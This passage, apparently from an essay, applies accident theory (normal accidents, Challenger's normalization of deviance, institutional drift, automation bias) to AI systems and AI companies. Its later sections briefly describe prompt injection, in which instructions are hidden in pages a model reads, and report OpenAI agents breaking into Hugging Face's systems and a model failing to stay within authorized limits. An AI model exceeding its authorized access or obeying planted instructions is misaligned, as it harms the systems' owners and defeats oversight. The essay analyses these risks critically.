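A much more disruptive software failure, with a simpler structure, began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its product. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million of them began restarting repeatedly. The failure took television stations off air, disrupted air travel and led hospitals to cancel appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*.

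CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the company's software, where one part was built to take 21 inputs and another supplied 20. The mismatch had gone unnoticed since February because the company's tests and earlier updates accepted any value for the 21st input. The July update required a specific value, so the software tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

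The CrowdStrike outage was closer to a component failure than to a normal accident in Perrow's sense. Engineers could easily trace the crash to the mistake, and no computer's crash caused another's. The failure was repeated millions of times because so many organizations ran the same software and received the same file. It did partly resemble the accidents Perrow describes, since several checks missed the error and CrowdStrike blames a "confluence" of issues. CrowdStrike's product uses AI, but the company describes the type of content in the update as separate from the AI.

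### Early arguments that AI is prone to normal accidents

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) argues that many uses of AI might be even more susceptible to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation, for several reasons. Operators cannot see why a machine-learning system produced a given output, so they may not recognize a near miss or learn from it. Networked systems act too fast for a supervisor to intervene. Automatic safeguards add parts that can fail unnoticed, and they encourage people to trust the machine. The paper cites American Patriot air-defence units that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, when crews formally in control approved wrong recommendations out of habit.

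The argument about speed is stronger than the one about opacity. A model can be impossible to interpret and still be harmless if a person checks each output before anything depends on it. Opacity makes interactions between parts harder to trace, but it does not create them. Maas partly accepted this by allowing exceptions. A biased program that advises on prison sentences does real harm, but courts act on its advice slowly enough for people to look for errors. He also thought that hospitals and transport operators shared an interest in safety that military rivals lacked. He worried about a "flash war" in which opposing systems escalate a conflict, as trading programs had worsened a fall in prices.

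Bianchi and colleagues were more cautious about the AI of 2023. They thought it was complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few people fed one model's output into another, and they expected that to change. They cited the 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) of the language model GPT-3 as a sign of complexity, but this is weak evidence, as a count of a power plant's parts would be. Translation software is a better example. Older programs worked in separate stages, with checks between them that could stop an error, while newer ones used a single network without those checks.

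Bianchi and colleagues also added two properties to Perrow's pair. AI is widely available, so a failure can begin in far more places than a reactor accident can. It is also incomplete, in that people deploy models they know are sometimes wrong. Perrow's operators expected a valve to work, whereas anyone who connects two models should expect regular errors. Bianchi and colleagues did not foresee fatal risks soon, partly because AI systems could not take on tasks they were not designed for.

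### What tool-using and interacting agents have changed

That reassurance is less convincing now that companies let general-purpose agents change live systems. Amazon's Kiro outage is an example of this tighter coupling, but not of a cascade between AI systems, because press reports describe one agent acting on ordinary infrastructure.

Agents also pass work to one another, usually in plain language. Conventional software often rejects an input in the wrong format, but a false sentence has the same format as a true one. How far the error then travels depends on whether later agents notice it. Let e be the chance that an agent turns correct work into incorrect work, and r the chance that it repairs an error it receives. If x is the chance that the work is wrong after a given number of agents, then after one more agent it is

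x(1 − r) + (1 − x)e.

With e at 5 percent and no repair, a chain of seven agents that starts from correct material ends in error about 30 percent of the time. If each agent repairs 20 percent of the errors it receives, the figure drops to about 17 percent, and if each repairs half, to about 9 percent. How much a longer chain raises the error rate therefore depends on r, the share of errors each agent repairs.

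Researchers have begun to study both quantities. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) ran chains of two and three agents 250 times each, which gave 1,250 responses to evaluate, and added chains of five and seven to look for later rebounds or levelling off. Some runs began with a planted false claim, and the study tracked whether each later agent corrected, weakened, preserved or amplified it. Planting the error separates an agent's failure to repair a mistake from its tendency to make new ones.

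In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the behaviour of individual agents can be used to predict how errors spread. They measured how each agent responded to errors in its input and combined the measurements to estimate the effect on the final answer. They tested the method with three models from the Qwen family, six ways of organizing the agents, and ten sets of knowledge and reasoning tasks. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method.

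The 0.84 figure measures how good the predictions were, not how often errors spread. If anything, it is mildly encouraging, because Yu and colleagues could partly predict the interactions, at least in workflows they had designed themselves. Interactions would be harder to predict among agents from different companies that interact without a common plan, as trading programs do.

### Shared models and correlated failure

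Errors can appear in many places at once without spreading from one to another. Suppose that 100 companies each have a 1 percent chance of a serious AI failure on a given day. On average, one company fails per day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more companies fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 rely on the same model and fail only when it does, the average is still one per day, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 fail at once. A company that looks only at its own record would see no difference between the two situations, but the difference matters greatly to a government that has to keep hospitals and banks running.

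A provider's outage is the simplest such event, and at least everyone notices it. A shared blind spot is harder to detect, because people often check an answer by asking a second system, and two copies of one model may agree for the same bad reason. This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition defeats several safeguards at once. If two checks each miss a fraction p of errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the same error is

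p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two checks each miss 5 percent of errors and their misses are independent, 0.25 percent of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 2.6 percent do, roughly ten times as many.

The formula does not give the value of ρ for real models. Buying from two companies should lower it, but perhaps not to zero if both trained their models on similar text. The CrowdStrike outage shows how far one fault can reach when many organizations depend on identical software, so the concern about shared models is reasonable. It does not show that any particular group of AI users is equally exposed, because some will have staff or other software that can take over.

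### Whether people can simply stop the software

A natural objection is that tight coupling in software, unlike in a nuclear reactor, is a design choice. The core at Three Mile Island kept producing heat after the reaction had stopped, whereas a stopped program does nothing and its owners can restore an earlier version. Designers can also add delays, such as the screen Bianchi and colleagues suggest, which asks the user to confirm an operation before the software carries it out. The Flash Crash is even better evidence for the objection, since a five-second pause helped to end the fall in the E-Mini and the exchanges could undo the worst trades.

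I would be a mistake, however, to treat restoring the software as the same thing as undoing the harm.

CrowdStrike distributed the faulty update for only 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to the company's statement in Bizz Buzz's *CrowdStrike* (2024). It took the company until 29 July, ten days later, to report that about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online. Hospitals had already cancelled appointments by then, which restoring the sensors could not undo.

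People also need time to decide to stop an automated system. Min and Borch studied Tyler Capital, a London trading firm that monitored its system in the United States through two undersea cables. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both cables. The system could still trade, but the staff could no longer watch it closely, so they followed a prepared procedure to shut it down. This took almost 30 minutes, though they would probably have moved faster in a real emergency. Still, in 2012 another firm, Knight Capital, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after dormant code became active.

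Stopping some automated systems is itself harmful. When market makers' programs withdrew during the Flash Crash, they protected their owners but left sellers without buyers. Min and Borch suggest stronger obligations to keep trading in bad conditions, but accept that firms must sometimes be able to shut down. An AI system that helps run a hospital or power grid would pose the same problem unless its owners had kept another way of doing the work.

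### Competition and the removal of slack

So coupling is partly a design choice, but competition may keep designers from loosening it. A company that requires human approval for each action will be slower than one that does not. Maas argues that rivals who gain from speed will cut back on safety even if they want to be careful, and Bianchi and colleagues expect that pressure to deploy first will displace testing.

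Finance offers some evidence for this. Trading firms pay for faster data and place their computers next to the exchange's. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in the three days before the crash, when high-frequency traders were net buyers in one second, prices rose in the next second and stayed higher for the following 20. That pattern fits the theory that slightly faster traders profit from the outdated prices of slower ones. A firm that paused for human review would lose that advantage. However, the finding does not show that the race for speed caused the crash.

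Firms and regulators sometimes preserve or restore slack despite competitive pressure. Tyler Capital gave up trading for about half a day because it could not monitor its system well enough, and Min and Borch note that owners who trade with their own money have a strong reason to be careful. After the Flash Crash, US regulators strengthened the rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. These rules restore slack for all competitors at once, so no firm loses business by being the only cautious one. CrowdStrike now releases this kind of update in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive it, but it made these changes only after the outage.

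The evidence is weaker for AI. The Kiro outage and the rushed repairs that banks complained about suggest that organizations sometimes give up time for checking, but they do not establish that competition was the reason. The good safety records that the high-reliability school collected offer little reassurance about safety where firms compete, because most of the organizations it studied are public bodies that rarely face competitors, as Min and Borch point out.

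## Normalization of deviance: how organizations come to accept warning signs

Perrow counted the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* among the preventable accidents, because people at NASA and its contractor had known about the fault for years. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of why capable engineers kept launching anyway. She called the pattern the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to accept a departure from its own standard because no disaster has followed.

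Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) summarizes the book, which draws on an archive of more than 200,000 documents. In her account, engineers and managers together developed a view of their situation that let them carry on as if nothing were wrong, despite repeated evidence that something was.

### How the accepted damage grew

The shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters built in segments. At each joint, two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, kept hot gas from escaping. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

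The first warning came in a 1977 test, before the shuttle had flown. Pressure made a joint open slightly when it was designed to close, which could keep the secondary ring from sealing. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers doubted that the movement would cause significant problems, and the joint continued to open under pressure.

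After each flight, crews recovered the boosters and inspected the rings. Four of those inspections led NASA to accept more damage than before.

| Flight | Damage | Reason for continuing to fly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1981 | A primary ring lost 0.053 inch to hot gas | Thiokol blamed holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and began testing the putty |
| February 1984 | Primary rings eroded in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inch, and a ring with 0.095 inch missing still sealed in the laboratory |
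| January 1985 | Hot gas got past primary rings, and for the first time heat affected a secondary ring | NASA's top-level review cited the short exposure to gas and the existence of a backup ring |
| April 1985 | A primary ring near the nozzle never sealed and lost 0.171 inch, and its secondary lost 0.032 inch | Engineers blamed a weak leak test and strengthened it |

Each time, engineers analysed the damage, found a reason to accept it, and judged the next flight by the new limit. At first the limit allowed no contact with hot gas. Later it allowed erosion of less than 0.090 inch, and then a leak in the primary ring as long as the secondary ring held.

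The last of these incidents should have undermined the calculation used to justify accepting the earlier ones, because the ring lost almost twice as much material as the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on the commission, raised this with Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall. Mulloy answered that the calculation assumed a ring that sealed, and that this one had never been able to seal. He said a leak test at higher pressure would catch such a ring in future.

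But the leak test also caused damage, because the test air blew holes in the putty and hot gas later passed through them. Rings near the nozzle showed damage on 12 percent of flights at the lowest test pressure, 56 percent after the first increase and 88 percent after the second. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol told the commission they had known of the connection. They accepted the holes because they wanted to be sure the rings sealed.

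They also relied on a backup that NASA no longer officially counted on. In December 1982, Marshall reclassified the joint as one that had no dependable second seal and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA waived its own requirement for a backup the following March, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the second seal would work in all but the worst cases, so it could still serve as a reason to fly in the early 1985 review.

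After the April 1985 damage, Mulloy placed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for every later flight. He told the commission that the restriction required him to present the problem at each review and show that it remained within past experience. As past experience came to include more damage, the requirement became easier to meet.

### Why each decision seemed reasonable

Vaughan argues that the people making these decisions did not see a trend. The shuttle was a new design that NASA meant to reuse, so everyone expected some damage after each flight. In the early years most boosters came back with intact seals. When a booster came back with a damaged seal, engineers usually found a local cause and fixed it, and the next few flights looked fine. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

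This explains the early years better than the last year. The commission found eroded rings, leaked gas or signs of heat on eight of the nine flights in 1985. Engineers could hardly have regarded such frequent damage as occasional, and some did not. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president that a similar failure in a joint between segments could kill the crew.

### The night before the launch

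On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Thiokol learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site might be about 26°F at launch time the next morning. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, on the flight that first showed heat on a secondary ring. After that flight, Thiokol tested how quickly a squeezed ring springs back when the metal moves away, which happens within a fraction of a second in a real launch. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not recovered when the test ended after ten minutes.

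That evening, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a teleconference, and Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. They had prepared in a hurry to get a decision before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin, and had sent out their charts without checking them together. NASA managers found errors in the charts and challenged the engineers more harshly than usual.

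Thiokol's representatives then left the line to talk privately. Their managers overruled the engineers and returned to recommend launching. According to Vaughan, nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites had been expecting to stop the launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reports that a Marshall manager decided not to tell the program's senior managers about the dispute. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

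Thiokol had no flight data below 53°F. NASA's reviews normally required engineers to show that a launch was safe, and under that standard the missing data would have stopped the launch. That night the engineers had to show that launching was dangerous, so the same lack of data allowed the launch to go ahead.

The engineers had better evidence than they realized. After the disaster, two investigators who were not engineers compared damage with temperature across all the launches, which the engineers had never done. The comparison is easy to repeat with the commission's table of flights. NASA raised the leak-test pressure for the joints between segments to its final level in early 1984 and flew 15 more missions before *Challenger*. All four that launched below 65°F had damage or signs of heat in these joints, compared with only two of the 11 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference,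 there would be only about a 1 percent chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the six affected.

That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the test was for a pattern people already knew to look for. The pattern is also not visible in the damaged flights alone, whose temperatures ranged from 53 to 75°F. Seeing it requires the undamaged flights, which engineers investigating a fault have little reason to study.

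### Whether the managers were calculating, careless or unlucky

Many people concluded after the disaster that NASA's managers had gambled with the astronauts' lives. NASA had promised Congress that the shuttle would largely pay for itself by carrying commercial satellites, so delays cost money. On this view, the managers understood the danger, broke the rules on reporting it, and launched anyway. Sociologists use the term "amoral calculator" for someone who breaks rules whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected penalty.

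Vaughan began with this explanation but rejected it. She found that the actions the commission had called violations conformed to NASA's rules, and she describes the disaster as a mistake rather than misconduct. Production pressure mattered mainly because it shaped what both engineers and managers regarded as normal. Following every procedure also reassured them that their conclusions were correct.

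Vaughan's claim that nobody broke a rule is open to dispute. The commission cites a NASA requirement that project managers report launch restrictions to the next level of management, and says that officials at that level apparently did not know about Mulloy's restriction. Mulloy insisted that he had told everyone about the problem with the rings. But even if Vaughan is wrong on this point, her explanation can still hold, because it requires only that the participants believed they were acting properly.

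People who broke no rules may still have been negligent, since a group can follow its own procedures and take less care than it should. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the commission concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. "Should have known" is a judgment of negligence, and Vaughan's evidence does not refute it. Her evidence shows how careful people can fall below a reasonable standard of care, which matters for preventing a repetition.

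The distinction also affects what regulators should do. Penalties can deter people who know they are breaking a rule but do little to deter those who think they are complying. Vaughan accepts that some misconduct is calculated, as when executives at electrical equipment companies knowingly fixed prices. But she cites Peter Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

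The *Challenger* disaster was also not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because a single part failed in a way that engineers had described in writing. In its list of critical parts, NASA had recorded that such a failure would result in loss of the vehicle and crew. Faster diagnosis or a simpler control room would not have helped, because people had already identified the danger and grown used to it.

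### Four mechanisms, and the Boeing 737 MAX

Barkett and colleagues find four mechanisms across cases of normalized deviance. The first, which they call production pressure, is the incentive to treat safety work as an obstacle. Over time, this pressure can shift the burden of proof onto those who urge caution, as it did at NASA.

False assurance from prior success means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Past success is some evidence of safety, though weak, so Barkett and colleagues go too far in calling this inference logically invalid. If each shuttle flight had carried a 4 percent chance of disaster, NASA would still have had about a 38 percent chance of completing 24 flights safely, as it did before *Challenger*. Even with a 10 percent risk, it would have had an 8 percent chance. Past success is even weaker evidence about new conditions, and *Challenger* launched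 in colder weather than any shuttle before it.

Vaughan coined the term structural secrecy for the way an organization's ordinary structure keeps people from learning what others know, even if nobody hides anything. Senior reviewers could not study all of the shuttle's 60 million parts, so they relied on summaries from the groups that did the work and could challenge only what those groups presented. This helps explain how Mulloy waived the launch restriction six times in a row without key senior managers knowing.

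The remaining mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight, and the main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. After its rival Airbus announced a more efficient airliner, Boeing modified its 737. Modifying it was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and spared airlines expensive simulator training. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power over the plane and let it rely on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable. Faulty sensor data then triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed after the pilots could not overcome it.

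Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorized to act on its behalf did much of the safety analysis for certifying the plane. Barkett and colleagues argue that decades of mostly successful cooperation had led the FAA to trust Boeing when it should have checked. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled agency engineers who raised concerns.

The 737 MAX is good evidence of weakened oversight, but it fits Vaughan's account less well than *Challenger* does. The O-rings showed warning signs on flight after flight, and NASA grew used to them. Boeing expanded MCAS before the plane entered service, so no one had been reassured by a long run of safe flights with the fault. Barkett and colleagues also write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that commercial pressure overrode their concerns, which sounds more like a calculated decision than they acknowledge.

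### Evidence from other industries

To show that the process is general, Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies, which they say found consistent evidence of these dynamics in every industry it covered. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) are more cautious in the review itself, *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, and call their findings preliminary. They searched four databases for work on high-risk industries such as health care, oil and gas, and rail. They classified 13 of the 33 studies as conceptual articles, and did not grade the studies for quality because most of the literature is conceptual.

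Sedlar and colleagues sorted the explanations in these studies into seven components, including production pressure and the lack of negative consequences. Structural secrecy and the loss of independent oversight are not separate components, so the review supports only part of Barkett and colleagues' list. Sedlar and colleagues selected studies because they used the concept, so the review can show how researchers apply it but not how often organizations normalize deviance.

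It also uses the term more broadly than Vaughan did. Many of the studies concern workers who knowingly take shortcuts, such as firefighters who skip safety checks before entering a building. Vaughan's engineers, by contrast, followed written procedures while departing from what the design was supposed to do. Enforcing the rules could reduce such shortcuts, but it would not have helped at NASA if Vaughan is right.

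The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 is stronger evidence, because NASA had already suffered one such disaster. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions. A few months before the accident, NASA moved foam loss to a less serious category of problem. A piece of foam then punctured *Columbia*'s wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. *System Effects* finds that NASA was complacent before both disasters because anomalies were so common on shuttle flights that neither the eroded rings nor the falling foam looked like a sign of danger.

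### From space shuttles to AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms now operate at the leading AI companies. Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, creates production pressure. When a model passes its evaluations and causes no visible disaster after release, developers count this in favour of both the model and the evaluations, even though the evaluations may have missed behaviour they were not designed to detect. Safety teams may raise concerns that never affect the release decision. The companies also write, carry out and enforce the policies meant to restrain them.

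Some of this evidence is weak. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who left AI companies and criticized them publicly, including Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, both formerly of OpenAI. These researchers may know a great deal, but people who leave in protest are not a representative sample of the staff. "Erosion" is also an odd word for AI oversight, which Barkett and colleagues describe as embryonic. The FAA had a long-established role that could weaken, while AI companies have never faced a comparable regulator.

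A more basic difficulty is that deviance requires a standard to deviate from. NASA began with a clear expectation that hot gas would not touch the rings, and engineers could measure the damage in thousandths of an inch. AI companies have few agreed limits. Barkett and colleagues reply that this makes the problem worse, because common practice becomes the standard and nobody notices a departure. That may be true, but the lack of agreed limits also makes their claim harder to test. The clearest standards available are the companies' own published promises.

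The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the concept to AI models. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his argument that companies treat the output of language models as reliable when it is not. One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read. Companies still let models act on these pages and documents. Usually nothing goes wrong, and Rehberger says people then become less careful or stop checking because "it worked last time".

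Past success is even less reassuring here than it was for the shuttle because an attacker, unlike cold weather, deliberately looks for the conditions under which a system fails. A company could process a million documents safely and still learn little about how its model will handle the first one written to deceive it. Companies could also check Rehberger's claim about reduced caution against their own records, by measuring whether staff approve a model's actions faster, or review fewer of them, after months without an incident.

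AI companies do have an advantage that NASA lacked, because they employ people who study exactly these risks and several discuss them openly. Barkett and colleagues accept this but doubt that awareness is enough while the incentives stay the same. The *Columbia* disaster supports their doubt, since it happened after NASA had lived through *Challenger* and a public inquiry into its causes. But NASA had no rival about to launch its own shuttle, so the comparison does not show how much awareness helps when companies compete, or how much harm competition adds.

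### Hindsight and the proposed test

Warning signs are easy to pick out once somebody knows which one preceded the disaster. Barkett and colleagues call this the most fundamental limit of their argument, because the full evidence of normalization exists only after the failure. They chose their three cases because they had been thoroughly investigated, and they say the cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster.

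Suppose, as a made-up example, that 600 of 1,000 organizations have normalized some deviance, and that ten of the 1,000 suffer a disaster, nine of them from among the 600. Investigators would find normalization behind 90 percent of the disasters, but only 1.5 percent of the organizations that normalized deviance would have had one. Normalization would still be worth preventing, since the disaster rate among the other 400 is only 0.25 percent. But an observer who found it at a company could not infer that disaster was likely.

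Barkett and colleagues also admit that the evidence from AI companies could instead mean that the companies are learning and adapting under difficult conditions. A company that relaxes a rule may have discovered that the rule was unnecessary. To distinguish learning from normalization of deviance, they propose tracking many revisions of safety policies over time. If companies are learning, the revisions should follow new safety information, whereas normalization of deviance should produce increasingly permissive revisions that follow competitive events, such as a rival's release.

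This is a sensible idea, but it would be hard to carry out in an industry that moves so fast. If important competitive events occur at random about once every two weeks, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one falls in the 30 days before any given revision, so finding one would mean very little. New safety information also arrives often, and a rival's new model can be both a competitive event and new safety information. The content of a revision is therefore probably better evidence than its date.

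### Anthropic's policy rewrite and OpenAI's pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable. An earlier version included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

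This revision counts towards normalization on the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, because the new policy is more permissive and the reported condition concerns competitors rather than new findings about safety. But a single revision cannot establish a trend, and this one does not look much like what Vaughan described. NASA's engineers did not think they were lowering a standard, whereas Anthropic changed its standard in writing. That is closer to a calculation, although not necessarily an amoral one, since a company might reasonably believe that pausing alone would only give the lead to less careful rivals.

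The test has no separate category for such a choice. Both normalization and deliberate decisions made under competitive pressure would follow competitive events, so someone using the test could mistake one for the other. A deliberate change can also make later normalization easier. Once an organization drops a pledge, continuing without the safeguards no longer breaks any written promise, and new staff may see nothing unusual in it.

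OpenAI's behaviour later that year suggests the opposite. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI announced a further pause in September. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that it also shelved a planned release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

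The pause in August is weaker counter-evidence than it may seem. Normalization depends on nothing going visibly wrong, and Sedlar and colleagues describe a harmful outcome as one of the few things that interrupt it. An organization that had come to accept warning signs would also be expected to stop after a public failure. The shelved release is stronger evidence, because OpenAI reportedly acted on a test result before the public had the model. NASA failed to do this when the rings came back damaged. But OpenAI made the decision soon after an embarrassing incident, while many people were watching, so it does not show how the company would respond to a similar result after two years without an incident.

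Policies and announcements also reveal little about the internal decisions that normalize deviance. At NASA, normalization happened in engineering reviews, where people repeatedly explained why the latest damage was acceptable. Outsiders could follow those explanations only after investigators had collected the documents. To look for the same process at an AI company, a researcher would need its internal record of unexpected model behaviour, including the limit that applied at the time, the reasons for accepting each case, and whether the limit then changed.

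## Institutional drift and the transfer of decisions to automated processes

Before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA's engineers had warnings and found reasons to accept the risk each time. An organization can also become more dangerous with hardly any warning, as many people each make small changes to their work. In institutional drift, an institution's practice gradually departs from its stated rules or purpose without anyone deciding that it should. Institutions can hand decisions to computers in the same gradual way.

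### Three models of drift

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes everyday work as movement within three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers press for lower costs, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures push work towards the safety boundary. Rasmussen compares the small variations in daily work to the random motion of gas molecules, and the two pressures give these variations a direction.

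Even a weak pressure has a large effect over time. Suppose a team's practice moves one step each week, towards the boundary or away from it. If both directions are equally likely, after 400 weeks the team will typically be about 20 steps from its starting point, in either direction. If 55 percent of the steps go towards the boundary, it will be 40 steps closer on average, even though 180 of the 400 steps made the work safer.

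Rasmussen adds that layers of protection can hide this drift. When several defences guard against the same accident, breaching one of them has no visible effect, so nobody learns that the margin has shrunk. Safety campaigns counteract the drift, but only while they continue. He therefore recommends showing people where the boundary is and letting them practise working near it. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* uses a computer simulation to reproduce the drift he described. The simulation shows that his account is coherent, but because it was built from that account, it is weak evidence that real organizations behave that way.

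In April 1994, US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer, attributes the accident to practical drift, which the book's publisher, Princeton University Press, describes as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each unit adapts the rules to its own circumstances, which usually does no harm because the units seldom depend on one another. It becomes dangerous when they suddenly have to coordinate and each expects the others to be following the written rules.

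Leveson, Allen and Storey describe how this happened in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. The helicopters entered the no-fly zone before fighters had checked it for hostile aircraft, which the written order forbade. They made the trip so often that commanders had granted an official exception, but nobody had told the fighter pilots, who had repeatedly heard that no friendly helicopters were in the zone. Because the exception was official, the gap was partly between two sets of instructions, so Snook's definition is slightly too narrow for his own case.

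Sidney Dekker, who studies aviation safety, describes drift in which the rules change along with the practice. His paper *Why we need new accident models* traces the 2000 crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261 to a worn screw assembly that adjusted the plane's tail. In the 1960s the manufacturer recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1985 the interval was 700 hours, and it rose to 1,000, 1,200, 1,600 and finally eight months, which meant about 2,550 hours at Alaska. No extension after 1985 exceeded 60 percent, but together they more than tripled the interval. Committees that included regulators and manufacturers shaped these standards, and Dekker writes that nobody broke a rule.

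That is probably too generous to the airline. The recovered screw showed no sign of adequate grease from its last scheduled service, so somebody may have failed to follow even the relaxed schedule. But the point about the rules still holds. Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, lists five features of drift: competition for scarce resources, small steps, sensitivity to starting conditions, unruly technology, and the contribution of the protective structure itself. The boards, regulators and procedures that make up this structure are supposed to control risk, but their approval can make each small step look safe. The publisher Routledge summarizes the thesis of his book *Drift into Failure* (2011) as failure emerging from the same relationships that produce success.

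Rasmussen's model would lead an auditor to measure how close practice has come to a fixed limit, while Snook's would lead the auditor to check whether separate departments still have accurate expectations of one another. Comparing practice with the current rules would not reveal the drift Dekker describes, so the auditor would have to compare those rules with the original reasons for them.

### What drift removes from a control loop

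Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A thermostat, a pilot and a regulator all need a goal, a way to act, a reasonably accurate picture of what they control, and feedback about its state. Leveson and colleagues explain accidents by asking which of these was missing at each level of an organization, from the people who handle the equipment to those who write the policy.

Drift can leave the goal intact while removing the feedback or the authority to act on that feedback. Alaska's technicians measured the wear on the screw, but Dekker notes that they did not have to record the results, so no one could see a trend. Six months before the shootdown, the army helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often and that they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighter pilots, but they did not get new radios until after the accident.

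Leveson's approach makes drift easier to test for. Whether an institution has "drifted" is often a matter of opinion, but an outsider can check whether anyone receives information about mistakes and whether that person can stop the process. Rasmussen's account of cost and effort is more useful for explaining why that information or authority disappeared.

### How a recommendation becomes the decision

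Suppose a benefits office buys software to recommend which claims to refuse. At first, experienced staff check each recommendation and treat it as one opinion among several. Most recommendations are correct, so the checks rarely change anything. If the software handles 1,000 claims a month and gets 30 wrong, and a proper check takes 20 minutes, then checking every claim takes about 333 hours a month, or about 11 hours for each mistake. The manager can see those hours in the budget but can't see the mistakes that nobody finds. Dekker calls this a feedback imbalance.

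The office then saves time in ways that each seem sensible. Staff check only the unusual claims. They have to write an explanation if they overrule the software, but only click a button if they agree with it. Experienced employees retire, and their replacements have never assessed a claim without the software. The office shortens its appeals process because few people appeal, and the officer who hears an appeal consults the same screen as the one who refused the claim. By this point the software's recommendation determines the outcome, even if the law still requires an official to decide.

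Each change removes something that control requires. Staff who lose their expertise can no longer judge a claim independently. Shrinking appeals cut off feedback, and staff have less authority to act when the software is hard to overrule. All of this can happen without any change to the software.

### Evidence on deference and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested it in 2023 by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were about 82 and 46 percent. Experience therefore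 protected radiologists considerably, though far from completely, which makes the loss of experienced staff more worrying.

People may also lose skill when they rely on AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for finding polyps. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. It also covered only a few months.

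Public officials may not defer to computers any more than to people. In Dutch experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023, participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. Equal deference can still be riskier for institutions when the advice comes from a program, because a mistaken program can mislead every office that uses it, while a mistaken expert misleads one. The experiments also could not show what happens after years of working with one tool, the period that matters for drift.

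### Robodebt

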